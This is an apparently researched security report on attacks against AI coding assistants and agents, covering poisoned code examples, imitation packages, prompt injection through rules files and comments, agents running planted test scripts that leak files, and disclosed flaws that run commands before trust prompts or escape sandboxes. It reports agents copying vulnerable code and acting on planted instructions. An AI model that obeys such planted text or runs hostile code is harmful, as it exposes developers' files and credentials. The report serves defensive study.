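The average success rate across eight models was 73.2 per cent, but this combines two kinds of harm. On two benchmarks of ordinary programming problems, the attack made models write incorrect code in 83.67 per cent of the cases they had previously got right. On a third benchmark, which tests security, it made them write working but vulnerable code in 52.26 per cent of such cases. The average counts each benchmark once:

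(83.67 + 83.67 + 52.26) / 3 = 73.2

The security result matters more here, but it rests on few tasks. GPT 4.1 solved 48 per cent of the security tasks before the attack, and the attack succeeded on half of those. The percentages fit a benchmark of 25 tasks, which would mean the attack succeeded on six of twelve. For the other models, its success rate ranged from 23 per cent for the larger Qwen 2.5 Coder model to 67 per cent for two DeepSeek models.

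Finding a name that worked took an average of 4,144 queries for each security attack on GPT 4.1 and 4,690 for each one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker also has to reproduce the victim's prompt closely enough for the name to work on the victim's assistant.

The main doubt about the attack is whether it would work with the prompts a real assistant builds. Each test prompt contained three functions that Štorek and colleagues had chosen at random from the same benchmark. They argue that this made the test harder, because a real assistant would retrieve more code and choose more relevant examples. But their prompt also told the model to follow the naming conventions and style of those functions, which probably made the attack easier. A real prompt also changes whenever the developer words a request differently or a colleague edits a nearby file, and the researchers acknowledge that a name that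 works in one context may not work in another.

The attack did work on a released product, GitHub Copilot. The researchers renamed one variable in a file that Copilot would read, in a web application built with Django, and then asked Copilot to write a search feature. With the original name, Copilot used Django's built-in protection against SQL injection. With the new name, it put the user's text directly into a database query. The attack worked consistently across several sessions, and it still worked when the variable was in a different file. Copilot's filter for vulnerable code did not catch it.

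The demonstration used Copilot versions 1.239 to 1.243. Štorek and colleagues reported the problem to GitHub, and their later tests suggest that GitHub fixed this particular attack. They do not describe the fix, so it is unclear whether it would stop a different renaming. Retraining may not be a general solution either. The researchers used examples of the attack to train three smaller models that classify code as vulnerable or safe, but the attack still succeeded against all three more than 87 per cent of the time.

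A developer who suspected such an attack would have had trouble tracing the vulnerable suggestion to the file that influenced it. None of the seven assistants in the researchers' survey (Copilot, Cody, Codeium, Continue, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine) let users view or limit the context it gathered. Six of them drew on other files as well as the one being edited, and Copilot and Cody could also draw on other projects.

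Tests may not catch the resulting mistakes. For almost half the problems in one benchmark, at least one model under attack wrote incorrect code that passed more than 90 per cent of the tests. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a function that failed only when given a list with one item.

### Steering a model towards a chosen package

Planted documentation can also influence which outside code a project depends on. Models normally use well-known packages in the programs they write. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) altered programming examples so that models would recommend imitations of those packages instead. If an attacker published a malicious package under an imitation's name, a developer who installed it would run the attacker's code.

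The altered examples had to meet the same two conditions as flawed code. Some changes raised the examples' position in the search results, and others added recommendations for the imitation. The table shows how often the model's code imported the imitation.

| Imitation package | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "safe" version of matplotlib (Python) | 67.7% | 9.7% | 25.8% |
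| A "v2" of pandas (Python) | 36.0% | 38.4% | 23.3% |
| A misspelling of requests (Python) | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| An imitation of scraper (Rust) | 63.3% | 67.3% | 95.9% |
| An imitation of DOMPurify (JavaScript) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 13.6% |

The results vary too much for one figure to sum up the risk. Names that suggested a safer or newer version usually worked better than misspellings, which the models tended to correct. Older attacks on package users, by contrast, often rely on a person mistyping a name. The models also did not reliably reject alarming names. GPT-4o-mini imported an imitation of the seaborn package with "malware" in its name in more than half the tests.

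Most of these tests gave the attacker a lot of influence over the search results. In the matplotlib test, altered documents filled an average of 7.4 of the top ten places. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3, the attack began to succeed more often once the researchers altered about 3 per cent of the documents that mentioned matplotlib, or 0.01 per cent of the whole collection.

The attack's success also depended on the search system's embedding model. Ye and colleagues prepared their documents using one embedding model and then tested them with three others. For the pandas imitation, success fell from 36 per cent to 30, 15 and 1 per cent. For an imitation of scikit-learn, it fell from 45 per cent to 13 per cent with one model and to zero with the other two. A vendor that uses its own embedding model would therefore be harder to attack in this way, although the researchers did not test such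 a model.

This attack is close to prompt injection, and the researchers describe the part that recommends a package as "more akin to an indirect prompt injection". But the recommendation reads like ordinary advice in a programming guide, so a filter that removed all such advice would also remove useful documentation.

An import statement can do damage only if the attacker has published the package and someone installs it. A developer who knows matplotlib might notice the odd name, but a coding agent with permission to install packages could install it on its own. Ye and colleagues showed examples of the attack working in Cursor and Copilot but did not measure how often it succeeded there. In 2025, they knew of no real attacks of this kind.

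### Does text search avoid planted code?

Claude Code, Codex and the current version of Cursor find code with text search, so a planted chunk does not need an embedding close to that of the question. Instead, for the attack to work, the planted code must contain words that the agent searches for, and the agent must read the result. Zhu and colleagues similarly measure the chance that an agent reads a planted file separately from the chance that the attack succeeds once the agent has read it.

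In tests by Lin and colleagues, keyword search seemed much safer than embedding search. With one planted function per request, BM25, the keyword method, returned vulnerable code 5 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for embeddings. With BM25, Code Llama's rate of vulnerable output rose from 27 to 33 per cent, but the planted code may have caused only part of that rise. Even if every planted function that BM25 returned led to vulnerable code, the rate should have risen by at most 0.05 × 0.73, or about 4 points, because 27 per cent of those cases would have been vulnerable anyway. The other 2 points must have come from something else, perhaps inconsistent judging.

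But BM25 was also bad at finding useful code. It put the right function first for 14 per cent of requests, compared with 79 per cent for embedding search. The requests described functions in ordinary language, which often shares few words with the code. The comparison also favoured BM25 because the attacker chose the planted functions with an embedding model. An attacker who expected keyword search could have chosen them differently.

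The difference in retrieval disappeared when Lin and colleagues planted a vulnerable function for every function in the collection. BM25 keyword search then returned vulnerable code 43 per cent of the time and embedding search 42 per cent. Code Llama's output was vulnerable in 45 per cent of cases with BM25 and 52 per cent with embeddings. Keyword search seems to have protected the model mainly by failing to find code that suited the request, a weakness developers would want to fix.

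A coding agent also searches text much better than a single BM25 query does. In the test by Xue and colleagues, it did about as well with grep as with an embedding index. An agent that can find the team's refund check by searching for "refund" can find the copied library's refund code with the same search. So when Cursor dropped its semantic index, it removed the stored vectors but probably did little to keep planted code out of prompts.

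### Do current agents copy the flaws they find?

Most of the attacks above used models from 2025 or earlier. The newest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, is small and ran with its reasoning mode off. Gadey et al. and Lin et al. also searched prepared collections of separate functions. In a developer's repository, by contrast, the parts depend on one another, and an agent can read the surrounding code, build the program and test its work.

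The best evidence on current agents comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave tasks to Claude Code and Codex and let them explore each repository with their own tools, without supplying retrieved examples or telling them which files to read.

In the main experiment, the researchers removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project at a place that once had a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The agent had to write the missing code from a short description. Each task had two versions. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version and mostly or entirely lacked it in the other. The researchers then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

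Each agent attempted both versions of the 20 tasks five times. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex wrote code that built successfully and avoided the flaw in 91 per cent of attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42 per cent when it was insecure. The average gap across five models was 35.4 percentage points, and the smallest was 25. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were new when tested, so newer and more capable models still copied flaws, and they did so without a semantic index.

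The effect was much smaller when the agent did not need the existing code. In a second experiment, three models wrote 96 small web applications in a repository that already held independent applications. Flawed existing applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty repository, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the agent relies on existing code. In the C and C++ projects, the agent had to study the surrounding program to complete the task. By the same reasoning, the copied card library is a greater risk if the new refund code has to work with it than if the library is only in the same repository.

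The 35.4-point gap in the first experiment compares secure examples with insecure ones, and the second experiment showed that secure examples make agents' code safer. Part of the gap is probably due to that benefit, so the gap overstates how much harm insecure code does compared with having no example.

Instructions changed how much the agents copied from existing code. When the prompt told them to follow the existing structure and style, the loss from flawed neighbouring code doubled for GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9 points. A team that puts the same advice in its rules file could have this problem without realising it. Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the gap in the C and C++ tasks, but every model still did worse with insecure examples. In the web application tasks, agents given this warning gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow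 the existing style. The warning seems to have made them rely less on existing code in general.

The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review the vulnerable code they had written, they identified the flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases. When asked why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5 per cent of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. This explanation is consistent with the experiment, in which only the similar code had changed, although a model's explanation of its own output may not describe the actual cause.

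Sun and colleagues studied existing flaws rather than deliberate attacks, although they expect planted code to exploit the same tendency. Their choice of tasks also favoured copying. Of 804 known flaws, each fixed by changing one function, only 253 had sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the same project, and the 20 tasks came from that group. Many programming tasks may have no close example for the agent to copy.

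An outsider would also have less control over the repository than the researchers did. When most of the similar code in a project was secure, the researchers created an insecure version by rewriting the secure examples throughout the project. The publisher of the card library can change only the library. If the payment service already has several functions that check file names properly, the agent may find those alongside the library's flawed one. None of these experiments shows how often a current agent would follow the one bad example.

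## When does an agent act on hostile text or scripts in a repository?

A flaw that an assistant copies into new code does no damage until someone runs that code, but a coding agent can do damage much sooner because it runs commands as it works, often with the developer's access to files and passwords.

An agent can act on hostile repository content in two ways. The first is prompt injection, where the agent follows instructions that a stranger put in the content. For example, the README in the copied card library might tell AI agents to run a particular command before doing anything else, and the agent runs it. The second is running hostile code while following only the developer's instructions. For example, the developer might ask the agent to run the library's tests, one of which contains a script that sends passwords to an outside server. The script is ordinary code and would do the same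 if the developer ran the tests by hand.

Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions helps against hostile text in a README, but not against a hostile test script. To avoid running the script, the agent would have to read it first and recognise what it does.

*Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the repository held no malicious code. Claude Code ran into an error and, while trying to fix it, ran an attacker's program that came from outside the repository. A scan of the project's files for malicious code would probably have found nothing.

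### Why a rules file has more influence than a comment

Like planted code, planted text must reach the model and then influence it. A rules file helps the attacker do both. The assistant loads it automatically, so the agent almost always reads it, whatever the developer asks. The model also has good reason to follow the text because it arrives as project guidance. Many rules files list commands to run, so one more doesn't look out of place, and the model has to judge whether that particular command makes sense for the project.

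A comment deep in a source file reaches the model only if a search matches it or the agent opens the file. Even then it arrives as tool output, which has less authority than the user's request.

*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) tested this harder route. The researchers planted text in 100 repositories with an instruction to run a harmless marker script. They then asked an agent using gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to explain what each project did and how its code was organised. The request didn't mention the planted text, so the agent had to come across it while exploring. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that the layout of a workspace strongly affects whether an attack succeeds.

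A project can also give comments more authority than they normally have. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for concealed text addressed to AI agents and found 2,281 examples in issues, pull requests and comments. About two-thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, for example to claim a task or hand it over. Across ten projects, a total of 47 of these notes recorded approvals or skipped checks. Anyone who can comment can write a note in the same format, so an agent that trusts the format alone may accept a stranger's approval as the team's.

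### Attacks through rules files

In *Your AI, My Shell*, an early and widely quoted study from September 2025, Liu, Zhao and colleagues planted 314 different instructions, one at a time, in rules files from a popular online collection. Each instruction described something an intruder might do, such as listing a machine's settings, copying files or creating a user account. These actions come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

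The researchers placed each file in an open-source project and asked the editor to reorganise the code according to the rules. They counted an attack as successful if the editor ran the command the attacker wanted, even if the command didn't achieve its full purpose.

Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses a model by itself, ran the attacker's command in 66.9 to 84.1 per cent of tests, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, Liu and colleagues also compared editors and models:

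| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen by Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The software around the model clearly affected how often it followed hostile instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them almost 36 percentage points more often in Cursor than in Copilot. Of the two named models, it was the more vulnerable in Cursor but the less vulnerable in Copilot, so a ranking from one editor would have been wrong for the other.

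The developer's request made little difference to whether the attacks worked. In a smaller test with 20 of the instructions, between 15 and 19 worked under each of five requests. One request was to rewrite the README and didn't mention the rules, but 18 of the 20 attacks still succeeded. This is to be expected, since the editor loads the rules file automatically.

The attacker's wording mattered much more. Of the same 20 instructions, 19 worked with one wording and none worked with another. A low success rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the editor would respond to a better one.

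Liu and colleagues measured these rates in a permissive set-up where both editors could run every command without approval, and they ran each test only once. They also counted actions of very different seriousness as successes. In Cursor's Auto mode, attacks that gathered information about the machine worked 91 per cent of the time and attacks that sent data out worked 56 per cent, though only nine of the instructions were for sending data out.

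The scoring seems sound. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the automatic verdict was right in 99.1 per cent of them, and that about nine in ten successful attacks had carried out the whole action.

The tests used Cursor 1.2.2 and VS Code 1.102, which date from mid-2025. Both products and their models have changed a great deal since, so the figures are better evidence of how effective attacks through rules files can be than of how Cursor or Copilot would behave now.

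### When the agent is only doing its job

In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues introduced CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), a benchmark that measures how often an agent runs planted hostile code during routine work. They added code that would send a file from the machine to an outside server to 20 popular open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4, which was allowed to run any command without approval.

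The researchers varied what a developer controls: the task, the wording of the request and the standing instructions. Four tasks, four wordings and three sets of instructions made 48 combinations. They tried each one on all 20 projects, with two ways of placing the planted code:

4 × 4 × 3 × 20 × 2 = 1,920 runs

Each run took place in an isolated container. An attack succeeded only if a stand-in for the attacker's server received the file.

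Zhu and colleagues also measured the alert rate, the share of runs in which the agent explicitly identified the planted content as suspicious, warned the user about it or refused to run it. A language model judged this from the transcripts. On a sample of 192 transcripts, it found the same number of alerts as human reviewers, although they disagreed about six of them. An alert doesn't mean the attack failed, since the agent can leak the file and warn the user in the same run, or do neither.

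| Task | Location of planted code | Attack success rate | Alert rate | Task completed without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Install and start the project | Build configuration | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |

Attacks succeeded about five times as often when the agent ran the tests as when it fixed a bug. Zhu and colleagues explain that fixing a bug involves reading and changing selected files, so the agent was less likely to run the poisoned one. The agent hardly ever raised an alert, so greater vigilance while fixing bugs doesn't explain the difference.

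The contrast between testing and setup is harder to explain. In the runs without added instructions, the agent read the poisoned file slightly less often when it ran the tests (72 per cent) than during setup (86 per cent). But once it had read the file, the attack succeeded more often during testing (51 per cent) than during setup (26 per cent).

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the task changes how the agent interprets what it reads. In axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, the agent noticed a suspicious command in the configuration during setup and warned the user before running it. When told to run the tests, it treated the poisoned file as part of the test tooling, then kept fixing problems and rerunning the tests.

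This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks also used different files, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the file. Warnings about installation commands are common, and a model may have learned to examine build configuration more closely than test code. The comparison between running tests and fixing bugs doesn't have this problem, because the planted code was in a test file both times.

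The figures also imply that some attacks succeeded without the agent reading the poisoned file:

- During setup, reading followed by a successful attack accounts for 0.864 × 0.264 ≈ 23 per cent of runs, but the attack succeeded in 29.6 per cent.
- During testing, it accounts for 0.723 × 0.513 ≈ 37 per cent of runs, but the attack succeeded in 44.7 per cent.

In roughly one in five successful attacks on these two tasks, the model had not seen the file that started the leak. A single test command can run hundreds of files without showing any of them to the model. Better judgement about suspicious code would have helped in those runs only if the agent had inspected the files first.

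### Why warnings did not stop the leaks

In some runs, the agent had standing instructions. One set contained ordinary skills, which are files of advice for particular kinds of work. Another added security rules to those skills, such as a ban on running unverified code or a requirement to ask before making network requests.

The security rules raised the alert rate from 10.1 to 14.8 per cent. The attack success rate fell from 25.5 to 22.3 per cent, but this change is within the margin of error, and the rate was 22.6 per cent in runs without any added instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that the warning often came while the planted code was running or after it had finished, by which time the file had already left the machine.

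Averaging their detailed results for each task suggests that timing does matter. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Task | No added instructions | Ordinary skills | Skills and security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and start the project | 29.6% | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| Run the tests | 44.7% | 48.8% | 43.1% |
| Add a feature | 11.9% | 16.9% | 15.6% |
| Fix a bug | 4.4% | 9.6% | 11.9% |

The security rules may have helped during setup, when the agent usually read the configuration file and could object before running it. They helped less during testing. Each percentage is based on about 160 runs, so even the improvement during setup could be partly due to chance. These differences don't show in the overall result because a fall in one row offsets a rise in another.

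The wording of the request affected attack success less than the task did. Short, vague requests reduced the rate from 25.8 to 20.5 per cent, apparently because the agent did less work. In one project, it ran two test commands instead of six and never reached the planted code.

Vaguer requests would be a poor defence, though, because the agent also finished fewer tasks. The share it completed without a leak fell slightly, from 42.5 to 40.5 per cent. Requests full of typing errors had no clear effect on attacks or alerts.

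### Do other agents do better?

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other combinations of agent and model, including OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. These results are for runs without skills or security rules.

| Agent and model | Attack success, all tasks | Attack success, running tests | Alert rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 41.9% | 12.8% |
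| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 44.7% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 12.2% | 8.5% |

Running tests was the riskiest task for every combination of model and software. In Codex, the attack succeeded about as often with the newer GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5.4, but it succeeded only a third as often when GPT-5.4 ran in OpenCode. The same model also behaved differently in Cursor than in Copilot.

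OpenCode and Claude Code may have had low rates because they left more tasks unfinished, not because they were safer, since an agent that stops early may never reach the planted code. Neither raised more alerts than Codex. According to the published list of runs, OpenCode completed 21 per cent of its tasks and Claude Code completed none, compared with 37 per cent for Codex with GPT-5.4.

Those completion figures are doubtful because Zhu and colleagues give 64 per cent elsewhere for the same Codex runs. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the comparison between tasks is more trustworthy than the comparison between agents.

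### How newer models respond

The strongest models of 2026 resist injected text much better than early results might suggest. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On coding safety tests, the model scored between its predecessors Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Digital Applied's (2026) analysis of the same system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for prompt injection in coding tasks, compared with 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8. The test used an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach after failures, and allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

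Anthropic tested resistance to prompt injection again for Mythos 5.1, which it released in September. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, reports that resistance improved further.

Real attacks also mostly fail against good models. Nakibly and Babo took the 43 attacks they had found in issues and pull requests and replayed them offline against five models. Four models carried out none of them, and the fifth, a small, fast model, carried out about eight (19 per cent). No attack worked once the researchers removed the concealed comments from the text. But about one in five of the attackers had named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so some of them had studied the project first. One of the attacks, from July 2026, tried to make an agent in Google's Gemini CLI project expose an access token.

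A dispute about Claude Code shows how much the attacker's effort matters. Since mid-August 2026, the agent has started by default in Auto Mode, where a safety classifier, rather than the user, approves individual actions. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Opus 5 in this mode on 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded.

The security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, built an attack specifically for this set-up. It began with a request to summarise a web page and ended with Claude Code running the attacker's code. It worked 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small number of trials. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that Anthropic said the behaviour was working as designed.

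Both results can be correct, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a varied set of attacks worked, while wunderwuzzi looked for one that did. Wunderwuzzi's demonstration used a web page, so it doesn't give a success rate for text in a repository. But it shows that an agent can resist every attack in a fixed set and still be reliably vulnerable to one outside that set.

Good results against injected text do not carry over to hostile code in the repository. Yang and colleagues tested 12 models in four agents on TrojanBench, a set of 384 poisoned repositories. Overall success rates ranged from 25.5 per cent, for combinations including Opus 5 in Claude Code, to 71.9 per cent, for GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex.

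None of these tests covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026.

### What a success rate depends on

The number of attempts can change a result completely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is about 55 per cent. A rate such as 0.41 per cent is therefore very reassuring if it is the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded within 200 attempts, but much less so if it is the share of single attempts that succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and a well-defended scenario may resist every attempt for the same reason.

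A result of zero also leaves some uncertainty about the true rate. By a common rule of thumb, after n independent trials without a success, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 720 runs, that limit is about 0.4 per cent. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike, so it may be fairer to count 72 trials, which raises the limit to about 4 per cent. Both limits apply only to attacks similar to those in the test.

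An agent's permissions affect both what it can do and whether a test counts an attack as successful. Liu and colleagues recorded a success when the editor ran the attacker's command, while Zhu and colleagues required the stolen file to arrive at the server. Suppose an agent obeys a planted instruction to send a file but has no network access. Liu and colleagues would count the model's mistake as a successful attack, and Zhu and colleagues would not. When a user has to approve each command, the result also depends on that user's attention.

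A team that wants to know its own risk would therefore need to test the agent it uses, with the usual permissions, on the tasks it delegates. For the payment service, asking the agent to run the card library's tests would reveal more than asking it where the code validates refunds.

An attacker who targets one company needs an attack that works on that company's agent, while an attacker who publishes a popular library gets a new attempt with every developer who opens it. At a success rate of 0.4 per cent, about four attacks would succeed among 1,000 developers.

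## What has gone wrong in released products?

Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly found ways for hostile content to run commands on a developer's machine through a coding assistant. The accounts of the flaws in this table describe researchers' demonstrations, not attacks on real users. An attack on Cursor in autumn 2026 did have victims, but it began with a leaked access key rather than repository content.

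| Made public | Product | What the attacker had to control | What could happen | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cursor, Copilot, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and others | Usually text that the agent read | Data theft and, in some products, running the attacker's code | Varied; 24 flaws received official identifiers |
| By June 2026 | Cursor | Text that the agent followed | Commands outside Cursor's restrictions | Fixed in version 2.5 |
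| 8 July 2026 | Six assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor | Files in the repository | Reading or changing files outside the project | Three vendors fixed it, two gave no fix date, one disputed it |
| 14 July 2026 | Cursor on Windows | A program in the repository | The program ran when the developer opened the folder | Ruled out of scope, but fixed |
| 10 August 2026 | Cursor's command-line agent | A settings file in the repository | A command ran before the developer had granted trust | Partly fixed in three days, with no advisory |
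| 2 September 2026 | Seven command-line agents, including Claude Code | The repository's private Git settings | A command ran without approval, in some agents before the trust question | Some fixed; four flaws still open on 1 September |

### Flaws triggered by opening a repository

When a developer opens a folder, the editor or agent automatically finds Git, works out which branch is in use and may run a setup step. If the repository can influence which command does one of these jobs, its author can run code on the developer's machine before the developer has asked the agent anything. The language model is not involved, so its resistance to prompt injection does not prevent this attack.

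On 15 December 2025, Mindgard, an AI security company, found that Cursor on Windows could run a program that came with a repository, because it looked for Git in several places, including the project folder. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a test with a harmless program, which Cursor started without asking and kept restarting while the project was open. An attacker's program would have had the same access to files as the developer.

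Mindgard reported the flaw that day but got no confirmation. It asked on LinkedIn for a contact, and in January Cursor's head of security replied that an automated invitation to the company's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, had failed. HackerOne, the platform that handled the report, closed it as out of scope on 16 January, then reproduced the flaw and reopened the report the same day. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April but did not learn whether anyone was working on a fix. It published the details on 14 July because it thought that withholding them no longer protected users.

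Cursor may have fixed the flaw the day before. In the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer cites press reports in which a spokesperson gave 13 July as the date. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also places the patch shortly before publication. Mindgard wrote that the flaw was still in the latest version it had tested, but that version may have predated the fix. In August, Cursor confirmed that its editor no longer looked for Git in the open folder and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor did not say which version first included the fix, so a company checking old machines cannot tell exactly which ones were exposed.

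MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) is the flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. On 17 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that a demonstration of the attack existed, which is the middle of its three exploitation levels, below active exploitation. CISA also judged that the attack could give attackers total control but that they could not readily automate it.

The second flaw affected Cursor's command-line agent. Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found it in an option that keeps the agent away from the developer's files by giving it a separate working copy of the project. According to *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026), the agent prepared this copy by running a command from a settings file in the repository before asking whether the developer trusted the project. The command ran outside the sandbox, which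 limits what a command can reach, even if the developer had explicitly turned the sandbox on.

Only people who used that option were exposed, but an attacker needed just a public repository, because an ordinary clone included the settings file. Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July. Three days later, Cursor released a version that ran the command only after the developer had granted trust. When Manifold published its findings on 10 August, the command still ran outside the sandbox. Cursor had fixed a similar flaw in 2025, five months before it introduced the new option.

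Manifold then found the same weakness in many agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws, which Manifold named GitSpawn. Agents run Git in the background to check which files have changed. Git's settings can specify a program to help with this check, and the agents ran whatever program the repository's settings specified.

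A normal clone does not copy those settings, so this attack is harder to deliver than the one on Cursor's command-line agent. The settings are kept when the project is shared as a zipped folder, on a shared drive or on a USB stick. If a colleague sent the card library as a zipped folder, a developer who opened it in one of these agents could be at risk.

In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code it ran before the user logged in, and in Grok Build it ran when the user first pressed a key. On 1 September, these flaws could still be exploited in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build, as could a second route in Claude Code. OpenAI published three advisories for flaws of the same type in Codex and credited three unrelated research groups, so several groups had found the problem independently.

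Claude Code also shows that such a flaw can return. According to Sonar, a code security company, a version from November 2025 stopped running the Git check before the user had granted trust, although a related problem remained. Manifold found the same startup behaviour again in a version from June 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within three version numbers, by 2.1.196. A social media post reproduced by Intruder, a service that tracks vulnerabilities, describes a separate flaw in which Claude Code applied a repository's settings before the trust question appeared, and those settings could turn off permission checks. Anthropic has patched this flaw too.

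### Flaws in what an agent can reach

Other flaws depend on the agent acting for the attacker once it is running. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* covers five such flaws in Cursor version 1.7 and earlier that could let an attacker run code, including one published on 3 October 2025.

The broadest set of flaws came two months later, when security researcher Ari Marzouk published the results of six months of testing under the name IDEsaster (an IDE is a programming editor). The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 flaws, 24 of them with CVE numbers, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed and Cline. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* adds Gemini CLI and Claude Code to the list and reports that every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable.

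According to Marzouk, vendors regarded the editor's older features as safe because they had been there for years. A feature that loads a settings file or fetches something from the web does little harm while a person decides when to use it, but an agent that follows planted text can use it on an attacker's behalf. Because many assistants share the same few editors, one method could work against several products. The severity varied, since all of the products could leak data but only some of the flaws let an attacker run code.

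A later newsletter from The Information, *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot*, warned that a flaw shared by agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft posed an immediate risk to businesses.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26268*, an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database, describes a way around the sandbox in Cursor. An agent misled by prompt injection could change Git's settings from inside the sandbox. The next time Git used those settings, it could run the attacker's command outside the sandbox without the user's approval. CERT.hr lists a severity of 8.0 out of 10, while Intruder lists 9.9. The lower score is based on a difficult attack by someone who already has extensive access, and the higher one on an easy attack by someone with little access. A company that decides what to patch first by score alone could therefore give the flaw a different priority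 depending on which source it used.

Approval windows can also fail. In *GhostApproval*, the cloud security company Wiz tested six assistants on repositories containing symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere. A program that edits a link may change the file it points to. All six assistants followed links out of the project, so an attacker could use one to change a file that controls who can log in to the developer's machine.

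| Assistant | What the user saw | Response by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the change | Fixed on 27 May |
| Google Antigravity | A request that named the link but not the real file | Fixed on 22 May |
| Cursor | A proposed edit that named the link but not the real file | Fixed in version 3.0, with an advisory on 5 June |
| Claude Code | A request that named the link but not the real file | Rejected the report; later versions show a warning |
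| Augment | No request at all | Acknowledged the report but announced no fix |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the change | Acknowledged the report but announced no fix |

In Wiz's tests, Claude Code identified the real file in its written reasoning but not in the approval window, where the user needed to see it. Augment also read a file outside the project and displayed the test credentials in it, so the flaw could expose private data as well as change files.

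Wiz and Anthropic give different dates for Claude Code's warning. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning on 5 February in version 2.1.32, nine days before receiving the report. But Wiz says it tested a later version, 2.1.42, and that the warning is present in versions from 2.1.173.

The problem came up again in November. In *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, 송 (2026) reports a researcher's claim that Claude Code's VS Code extension still hid the real destination of a link, although Anthropic had improved the command-line version. Anthropic closed the researcher's report as "informative", meaning that it did not treat the issue as a vulnerability.

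### Is a malicious repository the vendor's responsibility?

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report because the attack depended on the user confirming that the folder was trustworthy when starting Claude Code, and then approving the edit. Anthropic called such an attack "outside our current threat model", meaning that the product was not designed to withstand it.

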